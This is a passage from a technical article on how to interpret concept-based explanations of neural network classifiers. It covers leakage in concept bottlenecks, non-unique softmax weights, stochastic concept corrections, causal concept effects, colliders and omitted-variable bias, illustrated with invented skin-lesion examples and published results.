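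The evidence is weaker for realistic photographs. The penalty hardly reduced leakage on CIFAR-10, and the animal photographs had little leakage to reduce. The measured leakage for birds may be low partly because of how they were annotated. Every bird of a species gets the same concept values, so the recorded concepts probably determine most of the withheld ones and leave little to leak. Correcting several concepts could increase an ordinary bottleneck's error on some datasets, but on the animal photographs all the methods responded to corrections about equally well.

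Measures of leakage can also mislead. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) separates the extra information that concept scores contain about the label from the extra information they contain about each other's concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both for four designs, each trained once. The extra information about the label was 0.0523 for an ordinary bottleneck and 0.0017 for an energy-based one. But the energy-based model's figure was low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concept scores don't account for its predictions, even though they leak little about the label.

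*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes harmful leakage from a benign kind, which improves predictions while edits to the concepts still work. That is a reasonable standard for a model that people use and correct. But even benign leakage makes a weight misleading, because a chart would still show the clinic's contribution as part of the border's.

### Scores that look in the wrong place

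A hard score can also depend on parts of the image unrelated to its concept. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) covered parts of bird photographs and recorded how much the concept scores changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Covering the part that a concept describes changed its score by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for an unrelated part. In one photograph, the model still predicted the tail colour with the tail hidden, presumably from the head and body.

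The result fits a theorem in the same paper, although covered photographs are unusual inputs. If a concept is strongly correlated with others, a model can predict it accurately from those others alone. In the invented example, suppose the correlation between borders and rulers is 0.95. A "ruler" score that only checks for an irregular border would then be right for 97.5% of photographs. Its weight of 1 would be additional weight on the border, so the border's total contribution would be 3 per unit, and erasing a ruler would not change the model's output.

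### Different weights, same predictions

Even with perfect scores, the weights in some models are partly arbitrary. A model with several classes computes a logit for each and turns them into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

probability of class k = e^(logit of k) / (sum of e^(logit) over all classes)

Adding the same vector v to every class's weights leaves the probabilities unchanged for every input. It adds the same amount, v·s, to every logit, where s is the vector of scores. The factor e^(v·s) then appears in the numerator of the softmax and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels.

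The invented classifier can be written with separate logits for melanoma and benign lesions. All three versions below give identical probabilities.

| Version | Melanoma weights (border, ruler) | Benign weights (border, ruler) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0.5 | −1, −0.5 | 2, 1 |
| 3 | −1, 0 | −3, −1 | 2, 1 |

In the third version, an irregular border has a negative weight for melanoma and the ruler has none. An irregular border still raises the probability of melanoma, because it lowers the benign logit by more than the melanoma logit. A chart of the melanoma weights alone would therefore be badly misleading, even though each weight is the exact effect of its score on the melanoma logit.

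Only differences between the classes' weights affect the probabilities. For the 200 bird species, an analyst can report the difference between two species' weights for a concept, or subtract the average across all species from each weight. A penalty on squared weights has the same effect as the subtraction, because the penalty is smallest when the weights average zero across classes. A model with a single logit and a sigmoid doesn't have this problem.

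It can arise with a single logit if some concepts are mutually exclusive options. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, represent a bird's tail colour by 11 yes-or-no concepts, of which exactly one is true. Such concepts always sum to 1, just like the column of ones for the intercept, so they are perfectly collinear with it. Subtracting 3 from each option's weight and adding 3 to the intercept changes nothing:

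| | Regular border | Slightly irregular | Very irregular | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of weights | 0 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Second set of weights | −3 | −2 | 1 | 1 |

These invented weights give the same three logits, −2, −1 and 2, in both rows, but "slightly irregular" has a positive weight in one row and a negative weight in the other. The difference between two options' weights is the same in both rows. It is also the change in the logit when one option replaces the other, which is a sensible edit because a border that becomes very irregular stops being slightly irregular. Raising one option's score alone would describe a lesion with two kinds of border at once.

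If the model scores each option separately, the scores may not sum exactly to 1. Least squares could then find a unique set of weights, but only the scoring errors would distinguish it from the other sets.

### Editing one score at a time

Correlated concepts cause a similar difficulty. Because all birds of a species share their annotations, the bird dataset has at most 200 distinct combinations of its 112 concepts. Changing one correct concept will usually produce a combination that no species has. The weights still give the exact change in the logit, but the annotations can't be used to check whether the linear formula is sensible for a combination they don't contain. Koh and colleagues avoided some impossible combinations by editing related concepts, such as all the wing colours, together.

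A related problem is that correcting one concept in an ordinary bottleneck doesn't update the others. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a yellow warbler whose main colour the model got wrong. Correcting the main colour to yellow doesn't raise the predicted probability that the crown is yellow.

Their model predicts a joint normal distribution for the concept scores instead of separate values. When someone corrects one score, the expected value of another moves by

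(covariance of the two scores / variance of the corrected score) × size of the correction

This ratio is the slope from regressing the other score on the corrected one. With several corrections at once, the formula uses the matrix version of the same regression.

In an invented example, a photograph scores 1 for both border and ruler, which gives a logit of 3. The model's normal distribution gives the two scores variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. An expert then corrects the border score to −1. In an ordinary bottleneck, the ruler score stays at 1 and the logit falls to −1. In the stochastic version, the ruler score falls to 0 and the logit falls to −2. That is a drop of 5 for a two-unit correction, or 2.5 per unit, which matches the border's single-concept slope rather than its weight of 2. The published models convert the scores to yes-or-no values before the last layer, so their changes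 don't follow this arithmetic exactly.

This update makes sense when the expert is correcting a mistake. Learning that the border is regular makes a ruler less likely. But the covariance is symmetric, so correcting the ruler score also changes the border score, even though erasing a ruler from a photograph doesn't change the lesion. The update therefore doesn't generally give the total effect of changing a concept.

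Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that the stochastic model was 69.9% accurate on birds before any corrections, compared with 67.7% for an ordinary bottleneck with hard scores. Its accuracy also rose faster over the first corrections. An earlier method that predicts the concepts one after another caught up only when nearly all the concepts had been corrected, and took 15 times as long to run.

In *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) froze a trained bottleneck and added only a module for the covariances, showing that an existing model doesn't need retraining. They summarized the response to corrections as the area under the curve of accuracy against the number of corrections, scaled to a maximum of 1.

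| Model, on bird photographs | Accuracy before corrections | Area under the curve | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 67.4% | 0.955 | 7,204 s |
| Stochastic, trained from scratch | 65.5% | 0.967 | 8,134 s |
| Post-hoc | 68.4% | 0.968 | 740 s |
| Post-hoc, trained with corrections | 68.2% | 0.970 | 14,084 s |

The post-hoc training time covers only the added module. The gains are modest and come from a single dataset, and the post-hoc version, though faster to train, lagged behind the fully trained stochastic model for the first few corrections. The experiment is still useful for interpreting weights because the last layer stays frozen when the module is added. The same correction can then change the prediction by a different amount, even though every displayed weight is unchanged.

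*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to models with too few concepts. It adds 20 unnamed variables, which also change when someone corrects a concept. With 22 of the 112 bird concepts, this model reached 68.2% accuracy, compared with 49.0% for the stochastic model without the extra variables. Correcting all 22 concepts raised its accuracy above 90%.

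That response depended on a training term that rewards accurate predictions after corrections. Without the term, and with 500 unnamed variables instead of 20, correcting the concepts barely changed accuracy. The concepts still had exact weights in the last layer, but a chart of those weights would have left out most of what determined the predicted species.

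## When a coefficient equals a causal effect

People who ask about the effect of a ruler usually want to know how the prediction would change if the ruler were removed from the photograph. A surrogate regression compares different photographs instead, and a bottleneck weight gives the effect of editing a score. To tell when a coefficient equals the effect of removing the ruler, we need to define that effect without using a regression.

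Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the *causal concept effect* as

CaCE(C, f) = E_g[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

- I is an image, and f(I) is the network's output for it.
- C is the concept, which is 1 if present and 0 if absent.
- g is the process that turns concepts into images. It can be ordinary photography, or somebody pasting a picture of a car into street scenes.
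- E_g is the average over the images that g produces.
- do(C = 1) means that somebody sets the concept to 1. Without the "do", the formula would average over the images where the concept happens to be 1.

Goyal and colleagues show the difference with images of coloured bars. They trained a network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones, and made 90% of the vertical bars green but only 10% of the horizontal ones. When they switched a bar's colour, the network gave the same answer, so the CaCE of colour was zero. TCAV nevertheless gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible.

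It is sometimes possible to get the effect without changing any images. In the invented skin-lesion classifier, whose logit is exactly 2B + R, the ruler's effect follows from the *adjustment formula*:

E[logit | do(R = r)] = sum over b of E[logit | R = r, B = b] × P(B = b)

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) applies the general version of this formula to the inputs of any model. The formula averages the logit separately for each type of border, then weights these averages by how common each type is in the whole dataset. Half of the eight invented photographs show an irregular border, so the two types get equal weight. With a ruler, the logit is 3 for irregular borders and −1 for regular ones, so the weighted average is 1. Without a ruler, the logits are 1 and −3, so the weighted average is −1. Adding a ruler therefore raises the logit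 by 2, or 1 per unit, which is the ruler's joint coefficient. The plain averages are 2 with a ruler and −2 without one. They differ by 4, twice as much, because three-quarters of the photographs with a ruler also have an irregular border.

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, define an effect for a single input, the *individual causal concept effect*. In slightly simplified notation, it is

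ICaCE(x, c′) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′, U = u)] − f(x)

Here x is an actual input, c′ is the concept's new value, and u is the state of affairs that x came from. X is an input that u would produce if the concept had the value c′. Their inputs are restaurant reviews, so u is one diner's visit, and the average is over the reviews this diner might have written if, say, the food had been bad. In practice, they replace the average with a single edited review. Somebody rewrites praise for the lobster as a complaint and leaves the remarks about the decor and the waiter alone. The estimate is the resulting change in the network's output.

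The invented network outputs 1 only if a photograph shows both a bed and a lamp, so adding a bed changes the output by 1 in photographs with a lamp and by 0 in the others. The CaCE of "bed" is the average of these individual effects, which equals the share of photographs with a lamp.

A surrogate coefficient equals a causal concept effect, per unit of the concept, if:

- the regression includes every feature that the network reads and that is correlated with the concept;
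- it doesn't wrongly hold fixed a mediator or a collider;
- all relevant combinations of concepts occur in the data;
- the linear form is right;
- changing the concept is a well-defined operation.

### Adjusting for what the network reads

Suppose the doctors who use rulers also use a camera that gives photographs a blue tint, and a network raises its logit when the tint is present. If nobody has annotated the tint, the ruler's coefficient will include part of the tint's contribution. The size of that part depends on how strongly the tint and the ruler are correlated.

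The regression has to adjust for whatever affects the network's prediction, and the causes of the true label matter only if the network also picks them up. A medical researcher looking for causes of melanoma would have no reason to record the tint, which has nothing to do with cancer, but the auditor has to adjust for it because it affects the prediction. The researcher would record family history, but the auditor can ignore it if the border and the ruler are the only things in the photograph through which it affects the prediction.

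Janzing and colleagues distinguish an object's true features from the numbers entered into the algorithm. Those numbers cause the output whatever the causal relations outside the computer, even if the predicted property causes the features. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built a dataset in which a disease causes symptoms and an invented patient describes them in a forum post. Changing the headache in a post changed the predictions of all five language models they tested, even though it can't change the disease. For each model, the absolute changes in the class probabilities added up to between 0.36 and 0.53 on average.

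Using a model to infer causes in the world takes further assumptions. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) ask when a feature's effect on a model's output shows that the feature directly causes the real outcome. Among other things, the model must reproduce the true conditional probabilities exactly, and none of its features may be a consequence of the outcome. Each direct cause must also be in the data. If one is missing, at least one of its causes or effects must be there, and false positives are still possible. An auditor checking whether a model uses rulers as a shortcut doesn't need these assumptions, because a ruler can affect the model's logit without causing cancer.

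The auditor's own condition is still very hard to satisfy. Goyal and colleagues doubt that anybody can account for all the confounders between a concept and an image. Adjusting for the pixels doesn't work, even though they are the network's entire input. Two photographs with identical pixels can't differ in whether they show a ruler, so we can't compare photographs with and without one.

### Two causal graphs for the same photographs

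In the invented example, B and R have a correlation of 0.5. One possible reason is that a specialist clinic sees more irregular lesions and also uses rulers more often. The clinic then causes both concepts to appear, and neither influences the other. If a lesion's border became more irregular, the clinic and its use of rulers would stay the same, so the logit would rise by 2 per unit.

Another possible reason is that doctors add a ruler because the border looks irregular:

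R = 0.5B + noise

The noise has variance 0.75, so R has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with B, as before. If the border becomes one unit more irregular, R now rises by 0.5 on average. The logit rises by 2 through the border and by 0.5 through the ruler, so the *total effect*, which includes the change in the ruler, is 2.5. The *direct effect* is the rise of 2 that remains when the ruler is held fixed.

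| | The clinic causes both | Doctors respond to the border |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of B and R | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Joint coefficients of border and ruler | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Single-concept slope of the border | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Direct effect of the border | 2 | 2 |
| Total effect of the border | 2 | 2.5 |

The data and the regressions are identical in both cases, so the auditor has to find out how the rulers got into the photographs, for example by asking the doctors. More photographs wouldn't help, and the fit is already perfect.

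Individual effects depend on even more. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines a counterfactual output as the one that an intervention would have produced with all other external factors held fixed. Suppose the doctors respond to the border, and apply this definition to the four invented photographs with a regular border, only one of which has a ruler. If their borders were irregular, three of the four would have one. Assuming that no doctor puts a ruler away because a border looks irregular, the changes are:

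| Number of photographs | Ruler before | Ruler after | Logit before | Logit after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | no | yes | −3 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | no | no | −3 | 1 | 4 |

The average change is 5 for a two-unit change in B, or 2.5 per unit. But the three photographs without a ruler have identical annotations, so the audit dataset does not show which two would change by 6.

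Published definitions of CaCE differ on whether the other concepts change in response. Goyal and colleagues' equations change one concept and leave the rest as they were, so the border's effect would be 2 per unit under either graph. Toker and colleagues use the same name but let the change spread through the causal graph, which would give 2.5 if doctors respond to the border. In their dataset of job applications, gender influences the hiring label only through other concepts such as education and work experience. A classifier that learned exactly this would have no direct response to gender, and a regression that included the other concepts could correctly give gender a coefficient of zero, even if gender had a large total effect on the classifier's predictions. The direct effect is the one to use for checking whether the classifier reads gender from the text, and the total effect for checking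 whether women would get worse predictions because of their gender.

The direct and total effects can even have opposite signs. In an example from *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023), parents' income P raises school funding F, and both influence graduates' starting salary S. Without noise, the equations are F = 2P³ and S = F − P². If income rises from 0.5 to 1 and funding stays the same, salary falls by 0.75. If funding changes with income, funding rises by 1.75 and salary rises by 1. A model that learned the salary equation exactly would show the same two effects. Loftus and colleagues need a causal graph of only the predictors to calculate a total effect on a model's output, because they can get the output by running the model.

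Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *DiConStruct*, build such a graph into the surrogate. They require that the concepts fully account for the black box's behaviour and that no unmeasured variable links the concepts. Experts can supply the graph, or an algorithm can infer it from data. They tried three such algorithms, as well as a graph with no arrows between concepts, in which total and direct effects are the same. They call their concept attributions "total concept effects", but as they describe the last step, it holds the other concept predictions fixed, which would give direct effects.

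### Colliders

Adding a concept to a regression can make a correct coefficient wrong. Suppose a network's logit is 2B + H, where B is the lesion's border and H is hair over the lesion. Nobody has annotated the hair, but a regression on the border alone still gives the correct coefficient of 2 because the hair is unrelated to the border.

The auditor then adds the annotators' rating of how difficult each photograph was to judge. Irregular borders and hair both make judging harder, so the rating is a collider. Let it be D = B + H. The network's logit then also equals B + D, and the regression gives the border and the rating a coefficient of 1 each. The fit is perfect, but the border's coefficient is half its effect, and the rating is not even an input to the network. Among photographs with the same rating, those with more irregular borders have less hair, so the regression subtracts some of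 the hair's contribution from the border's.

Selecting the photographs can do the same. The hospital archive keeps only photographs with an irregular border, a ruler or both. If the two concepts are independent and each appears in half of all photographs before selection, the archive holds equal numbers with both, only a border and only a ruler. The original classifier gives these logits of 3, 1 and −1, respectively. Photographs with a ruler average 1, and so do those without one, so the ruler's single-concept slope is zero. A regression on both concepts still gives 2 for the border and 1 for the ruler, because it includes everything the network uses.

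### Missing combinations and wrong shapes

Suppose no photograph in the audit dataset shows a ruler next to a regular border, and a hypothetical network agrees with 2B + R on the three combinations in the dataset but outputs a logit of 3 instead of −1 for the missing one. Least squares fits the data exactly, with coefficients of 2 for B and 1 for R. Adding a ruler would raise the network's logit by 2 next to an irregular border and by 6 next to a regular one. If both kinds of border are equally common, the average effect is 4, or 2 per unit of R, which is twice the ruler's coefficient.

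Statisticians call the requirement that all relevant combinations occur *positivity*. In medicine, some combinations may be impossible or unethical to produce, but an auditor of a neural network can often make a photograph with the missing combination and run the network on it.

Even when every combination of concepts occurs, the linear form can be wrong. Suppose the bed-and-lamp network is given ten photographs, of which one shows both a bed and a lamp, one only a bed, one only a lamp and seven neither. The presence of a bed affects the output only in the two photographs with a lamp, so the CaCE of "bed" is 0.2, but its joint coefficient is 4/11, or about 0.36. When beds and lamps were independent and equally rare, the coefficient was 0.2, which happened to equal the average effect. The two now differ because the concepts are correlated, although the network and the frequency of each concept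 are the same.

### The Table 2 fallacy

In a medical paper, the first table often describes the patients and the second lists the coefficients from one regression. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) warns against reading all the coefficients in the second table as the same kind of effect. In its example, researchers want to know whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke, and they adjust for smoking and age. Age influences smoking, both influence the risk of infection, and age, smoking and infection all influence the risk of stroke.

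The coefficient on HIV is then a total effect. The coefficient on smoking is a direct effect, because it leaves out any effect smoking has by making HIV infection more likely. The coefficient on age leaves out any effect age has through smoking or HIV.

If an unmeasured variable influences only smoking and stroke, the HIV coefficient is still right, because adjusting for smoking blocks the path from that variable to HIV. But the smoking coefficient is confounded. The age coefficient is also wrong, because the regression holds smoking fixed, and smoking is a common effect of age and the unmeasured variable. The table presents all three coefficients in the same way, so readers can't tell from it that only the HIV coefficient is a valid effect.

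Readers of a chart of concept weights can make the same mistake. If doctors add rulers because of the border, the ruler's coefficient of 1 is its total effect, since the ruler changes nothing else that the network reads. The border's coefficient of 2, from the same regression, is only its direct effect. To estimate the border's total effect, the auditor should leave the ruler out of the regression, which gives 2.5. But if the clinic causes both concepts, leaving out the ruler still gives 2.5, which is then the wrong estimate of the border's total effect.

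The usual remedy is a separate regression for each variable of interest. *Reflection on modern methods* says that estimating the effect of a different exposure generally requires a different model. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, goes further and says the coefficients of the adjustment variables are not worth reporting. Auditors who followed that advice would report only one concept's weight from each regression.

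That seems too strict for concept explanations. If a correct linear equation includes everything the network reads, every joint coefficient is a direct effect, so all the bars can be read the same way. Treating them as total effects would be the fallacy. If the list of concepts is incomplete, though, a chart can mix correct and incorrect bars, as in the stroke example. Westreich and Greenland recommend drawing the causal graph first and stating which kind of effect each number is meant to estimate. Auditors could do this too, with little effort.

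### Can a concept change alone?

So far we have assumed that someone could change a concept without changing the rest of the photograph. Goyal and colleagues note that this assumption can fail when concepts are mutually exclusive. An auditor can then treat the exclusive options as values of one concept, such as the type of border, and ask what happens when one replaces another.

Other concepts are tied together by definition. Loftus and colleagues give the example of population, GDP and GDP per capita, where nobody can change one without changing at least one of the others. The same is true of the length, width and area of a rectangular patch. A network could respond to all three, and a regression could give each a coefficient, but the coefficient on area wouldn't be the effect of changing area alone, because no such change is possible.

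A concept may also be a summary of several finer properties. Suppose border irregularity is the sum of notches N and fading edges F, and an invented network's logit is 3N + F + R. If notches and fading vary equally and are equally correlated with rulers, a regression on irregularity and rulers gives the familiar coefficients of 2 and 1. But the effect of one more unit of irregularity depends on how it comes about:

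| Change in notches | Change in fading | Change in irregularity | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | +1 | +3 |
| +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 | +2 |
| 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +2 | +1 | −1 |

*Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of such a summary is generally ambiguous until we specify how its components change. In the last row, the lesion becomes more irregular and the logit falls, even though notches and fading each raise the logit. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) proves that an estimated effect of a summary can likewise be negative even when every component has a positive effect.

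*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) argues that even the direction of causation between two summaries can depend on which actions are available. In its example, one component of X influences a component of Y, while another component of Y influences another component of X. Depending on which component an action changes, changing the average of X's components can change the average of Y's, or changing the average of Y's can change the average of X's. This is a serious problem for arrows between concepts, and therefore for total effects. It doesn't affect the arrow from the image to the prediction, because the prediction can't change the image.

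One reply is to include the method of change in the definition. The subscript g in the CaCE formula already does this by specifying the process, such as pasting in a standard picture of a ruler. The average effect then applies to that process, and a different ruler might have another effect. For some concepts, it is harder to choose a method. Goyal and colleagues consider the effect of "male" on a classifier that recognizes doctors. Ideally, they would replace each male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and position, but someone would still have to choose her hairstyle.

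Another reply is to choose concepts that have the same effect however they are changed. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) builds its high-level variables by grouping low-level states with the same effects, so it can allow any low-level change that gives a variable the desired value. "Irregular border" would not qualify in the example because notches and fading have different effects, and an auditor would have to split it into those two concepts. Human vocabulary often won't match such groups, and finding them takes experiments on the network.

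When concepts can't be separated, the auditor can still ask how changing several of them together affects the logit. For example, lengthening a rectangular patch while keeping its width fixed is a well-defined change that increases both length and area. Its effect on the logit combines the contributions of both.

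## Missing concepts and omitted-variable bias

A regression can adjust only for annotated concepts. Suppose nobody annotated the borders in the audit dataset for the invented skin-lesion classifier, whose logit is exactly 2B + R. The auditor then has to regress the logit on the ruler alone, and the ruler's coefficient includes part of the border's contribution.

To find out how much, start with the regression that the auditor would have run with both concepts:

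logit = b_R·R + b_B·B + e

Next, regress the missing concept on the recorded one. The slope is d and the residual is u:

B = d·R + u

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

logit = (b_R + b_B·d)·R + (b_B·u + e)

Neither u nor e has any correlation with R, so the last bracket has none either. That makes this equation the least-squares fit of the logit on the ruler alone. In words:

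reported coefficient = the concept's own coefficient + the missing concept's coefficient × the slope of the missing concept on the reported one

The product at the end is the *omitted-variable bias*. *Linear Model and Extensions* calls the equation Cochran's formula and stresses that it is purely algebraic, so it holds in any dataset. If the regression includes other concepts, d is the reported concept's coefficient in a regression that predicts the missing concept from all the recorded ones. If several concepts are missing, the bias is the sum of one such product for each.

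In the invented example both variances are 1, so d equals the correlation r, and the ruler's coefficient is 1 + 2r.

| Correlation of border and ruler | Ruler's coefficient without the border | Compared with the correct value of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | doubled |
| 0 | 1 | correct |
| −0.5 | 0 | hidden |
| −0.8 | −0.6 | reversed |

A negative correlation could arise if a clinic photographs irregular lesions in close-up, which leaves no room for a ruler. These 20 invented photographs have a correlation of −0.8:

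| Number of photographs | Border | Ruler | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | irregular | yes | 3 |
| 9 | irregular | no | 1 |
| 9 | regular | yes | −1 |
| 1 | regular | no | −3 |

Among photographs of lesions with the same border, those with a ruler have logits 2 higher. But the average logit is −0.6 for photographs with a ruler and 0.6 for those without one, because most of the rulers lie next to lesions with regular borders. An auditor who has only the ruler annotations would conclude that rulers make this classifier less likely to predict melanoma.

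Collecting more photographs doesn't remove the bias. With 400 photographs, the ruler's coefficient is estimated at −0.6 with a standard error of 0.06, which puts it ten standard errors from zero. With 40,000, the estimate is a hundred standard errors from zero and still has the wrong sign.

Recording more concepts usually helps, but it can make a coefficient less accurate. Suppose glare from the flash lowers the logit, and the logit equals 2B + R − 2G. The ruler has a correlation of 0.5 with both border and glare, which are otherwise unrelated. A regression on the ruler alone gives it a coefficient of 1 + 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct because the biases from border and glare cancel. If the auditor then annotates the borders but not the glare, only the bias from glare remains, and the ruler's coefficient falls to zero.

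In a linear regression, leaving out a concept shifts an included concept's coefficient by a product: the missing concept's coefficient times the included concept's coefficient in a regression that predicts the missing concept from the included ones. This shift is a bias only if the missing concept isn't a mediator, that is, a concept through which the included one affects the output. For example, if doctors place rulers in photos of skin lesions because of the lesion's border, the ruler is a mediator, and leaving it out gives the border's total effect, including the part that comes through the ruler.

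### How strong would a missing concept have to be?

Nobody can calculate the bias from a concept that isn't in the data. But an auditor can calculate how strong a missing concept would have to be to overturn a conclusion, which is the purpose of *sensitivity analysis*. The formula above is awkward for this because it depends on the missing concept's units. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, use shares of variance instead:

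bias = ρ × √(R²_Y) × √(R²_C / (1 − R²_C)) × S

- R²_Y is the share of the logit's residual variance that the missing concept explains.
- R²_C is the share of the reported concept's variance that the missing concept explains, after the other recorded concepts have explained what they can.
- S is the square root of the logit's residual variance divided by the variance of the reported concept that the other recorded concepts leave unexplained. The auditor can calculate it from the data.
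- ρ, between −1 and 1, measures whether the errors that the omission causes in predicting the logit and in predicting the reported concept go together.

With one missing concept in a linear equation, ρ is always 1 or −1, but in nonlinear cases it can be zero. In one example, U has a normal distribution, the reported variable is U², and the outcome is U plus a multiple of U². U accounts for all the explainable variation in both, but leaving it out causes no bias because U and U² are uncorrelated.

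In the invented example with a correlation of 0.5, the logit's variance is 7. A regression on the ruler explains 4 of this and leaves 3, so S is √3. The border explains all of the logit's remaining variance and 25% of the ruler's variance. The size of the bias is therefore 1 × √(0.25/0.75) × √3 = 1, as before.

Suppose an auditor knows only that the ruler's coefficient is 2 and S is √3. Researchers who study people can often argue that any missing variable explains only a small share of the residual variance. A network's output has no chance variation, so missing properties could explain all of the residual variance, and the auditor's safest choice is to set R²_Y to 1 and consider only R²_C. The ruler's true coefficient could then be zero only if the missing properties explained at least 57% of the variation in rulers. If they explain at most 25%, the true coefficient must lie between 1 and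 3.

Chernozhukov and colleagues summarize such calculations in a *robustness value*. If the missing variables explain less than this share of the remaining variance in both the outcome and the reported variable, they can't overturn the conclusion. Ignoring sampling error, the ruler's robustness value is 67%. An auditor should be careful with this number, because the unrecorded properties of a photograph explain all of the logit's remaining variance, so they would need to explain only 57% of the remaining variance in rulers to overturn the conclusion.

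They apply the method to 401(k) plans, retirement accounts that some American employers offer. Eligible people had $19,559 more in net financial assets than others, but the difference fell to about $9,000 after adjusting for income, age and other characteristics. The robustness value, this time allowing for sampling error, was 5.4%. The researchers then estimated how much missing employer characteristics might plausibly matter, based partly on employers' contributions to the accounts. Their estimates were about 4% for assets and 3% for eligibility, which isn't enough to remove the effect.

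That reasoning relied on knowing what was missing. When analysts don't know, they often compare a hypothetical missing variable with the strongest ones they have recorded. This seems risky for an auditor looking for shortcuts, because a shortcut that nobody thought to annotate may well correlate with rulers more strongly than any annotated concept does.

### Controlling for the rest of the input

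An auditor could adjust for a numerical representation of everything else in the input instead of guessing how strong the missing concepts are. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) studies this approach for estimating how one attribute of a text, such as humour, affects readers. Funny texts also tend to be more optimistic, so comparing them with other texts mixes the effect of humour with that of optimism. The *isolated effect* is the effect of the attribute when the rest of the text has the same distribution with and without it. The paper's outcomes concern people, but a network's prediction could replace a reader's reaction as the outcome.

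No representation captures the whole rest of a text, so whatever it leaves out can cause omitted-variable bias. Lin and colleagues adapt the bound from Chernozhukov and colleagues and measure two properties of a representation:

- *Fidelity* is the mean squared error when a model predicts the outcome from the attribute and the representation.
- *Overlap* is the mean square of the weights 1/P, where P is the probability, given the representation, that the text has the attribute value it actually has.

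Smaller values are better for both. The square root of their product serves as S, so it determines how much bias a missing variable of a given strength can cause.

A richer representation usually improves fidelity, but it also tends to predict the attribute, which worsens overlap. If the attribute occurs in half the texts and the representation contains no information about it, every weight is 2 and the overlap measure is 4. If the representation gives every text a 99% or 1% chance of having the attribute, the measure rises to about 101, and the mean squared error would have to fall by a factor of about 25 to keep the bound unchanged. The few texts with an unexpected attribute value also get weights of 100, so the estimate depends heavily on them.

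Lin and colleagues first tested their estimator on Amazon reviews. They took ten categories of words, such as internet slang, and generated the number of "helpful" votes from a linear formula plus noise, so that they knew each category's effect. Then they estimated one category's effect while adjusting for between two and nine of the others. Adjusting for more categories brought the estimates closer to the truth, because fidelity improved more than overlap worsened.

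The second test used Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide. The outcome was whether the writer had lost more than 5% of their body weight, and a clinical trial provided the correct effect for comparison. The results were much less clear here, because every representation gave a 95% confidence interval that included both the trial's effect and zero.

The trade-off in the test still didn't depend only on size. MPNet, a large sentence embedding, had far worse overlap than two others with the same number of dimensions. Reducing it to 200 dimensions improved the overlap with little change in fidelity, and moved the estimate inside the trial's confidence interval. The estimate closest to the trial result used a representation made of scores for at most a few hundred named categories. Some of the estimated overlap measures were negative, which is impossible for an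 average of squares. Lin and colleagues attribute this to noise in the estimation.

A network's own activations are a bad control when explaining its predictions, even though they contain everything the network uses. Suppose the last layer of the invented classifier has a single activation, equal to 2B + R. A regression of the logit on the ruler and this activation gives the activation a coefficient of 1 and the ruler a coefficient of 0. The ruler influences the logit only through the activation, so adjusting for this mediator removes the ruler's effect along with the confounding. If the last layer instead has two activations, one equal to B and one to R, the ruler concept is identical to the second activation, and the data can't determine how to split the coefficient between them.

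The same thing happens in any network whose output is a linear function of its last layer. The last layer's activations predict the logit perfectly, so adding a concept can't improve the prediction. An auditor needs a representation that excludes the ruler, perhaps from a separate model that receives a copy of the photograph with the ruler covered. Even then, the rest of the photograph may predict the ruler's presence so well that little independent variation in it remains.

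### Pseudo-concepts for what nobody annotated

Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, try to correct for missing concepts using a language model's hidden states. They combine the values in its last layer into a small set of features, then subtract from each feature everything that the recorded concepts predict linearly. The remainders, which they call pseudo-concepts, are uncorrelated with every recorded concept. Finally, they fit a linear regression of the network's output on the recorded concepts and the pseudo-concepts together. They argue that the pseudo-concepts supply the information that the annotations lack, without causing collinearity.

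They tested the method on restaurant reviews from the CEBaB dataset, annotated for food, service, ambiance and noise. They withheld one or two of these four concepts and predicted how a sentiment classifier's output would change when a person rewrote a review to change a recorded concept. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual changes, so lower is better.

| Classifier | Two missing, recorded concepts only | Two missing, MCCE | One missing, recorded concepts only | One missing, MCCE |
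|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.29 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| RoBERTa | 1.30 | 0.98 | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

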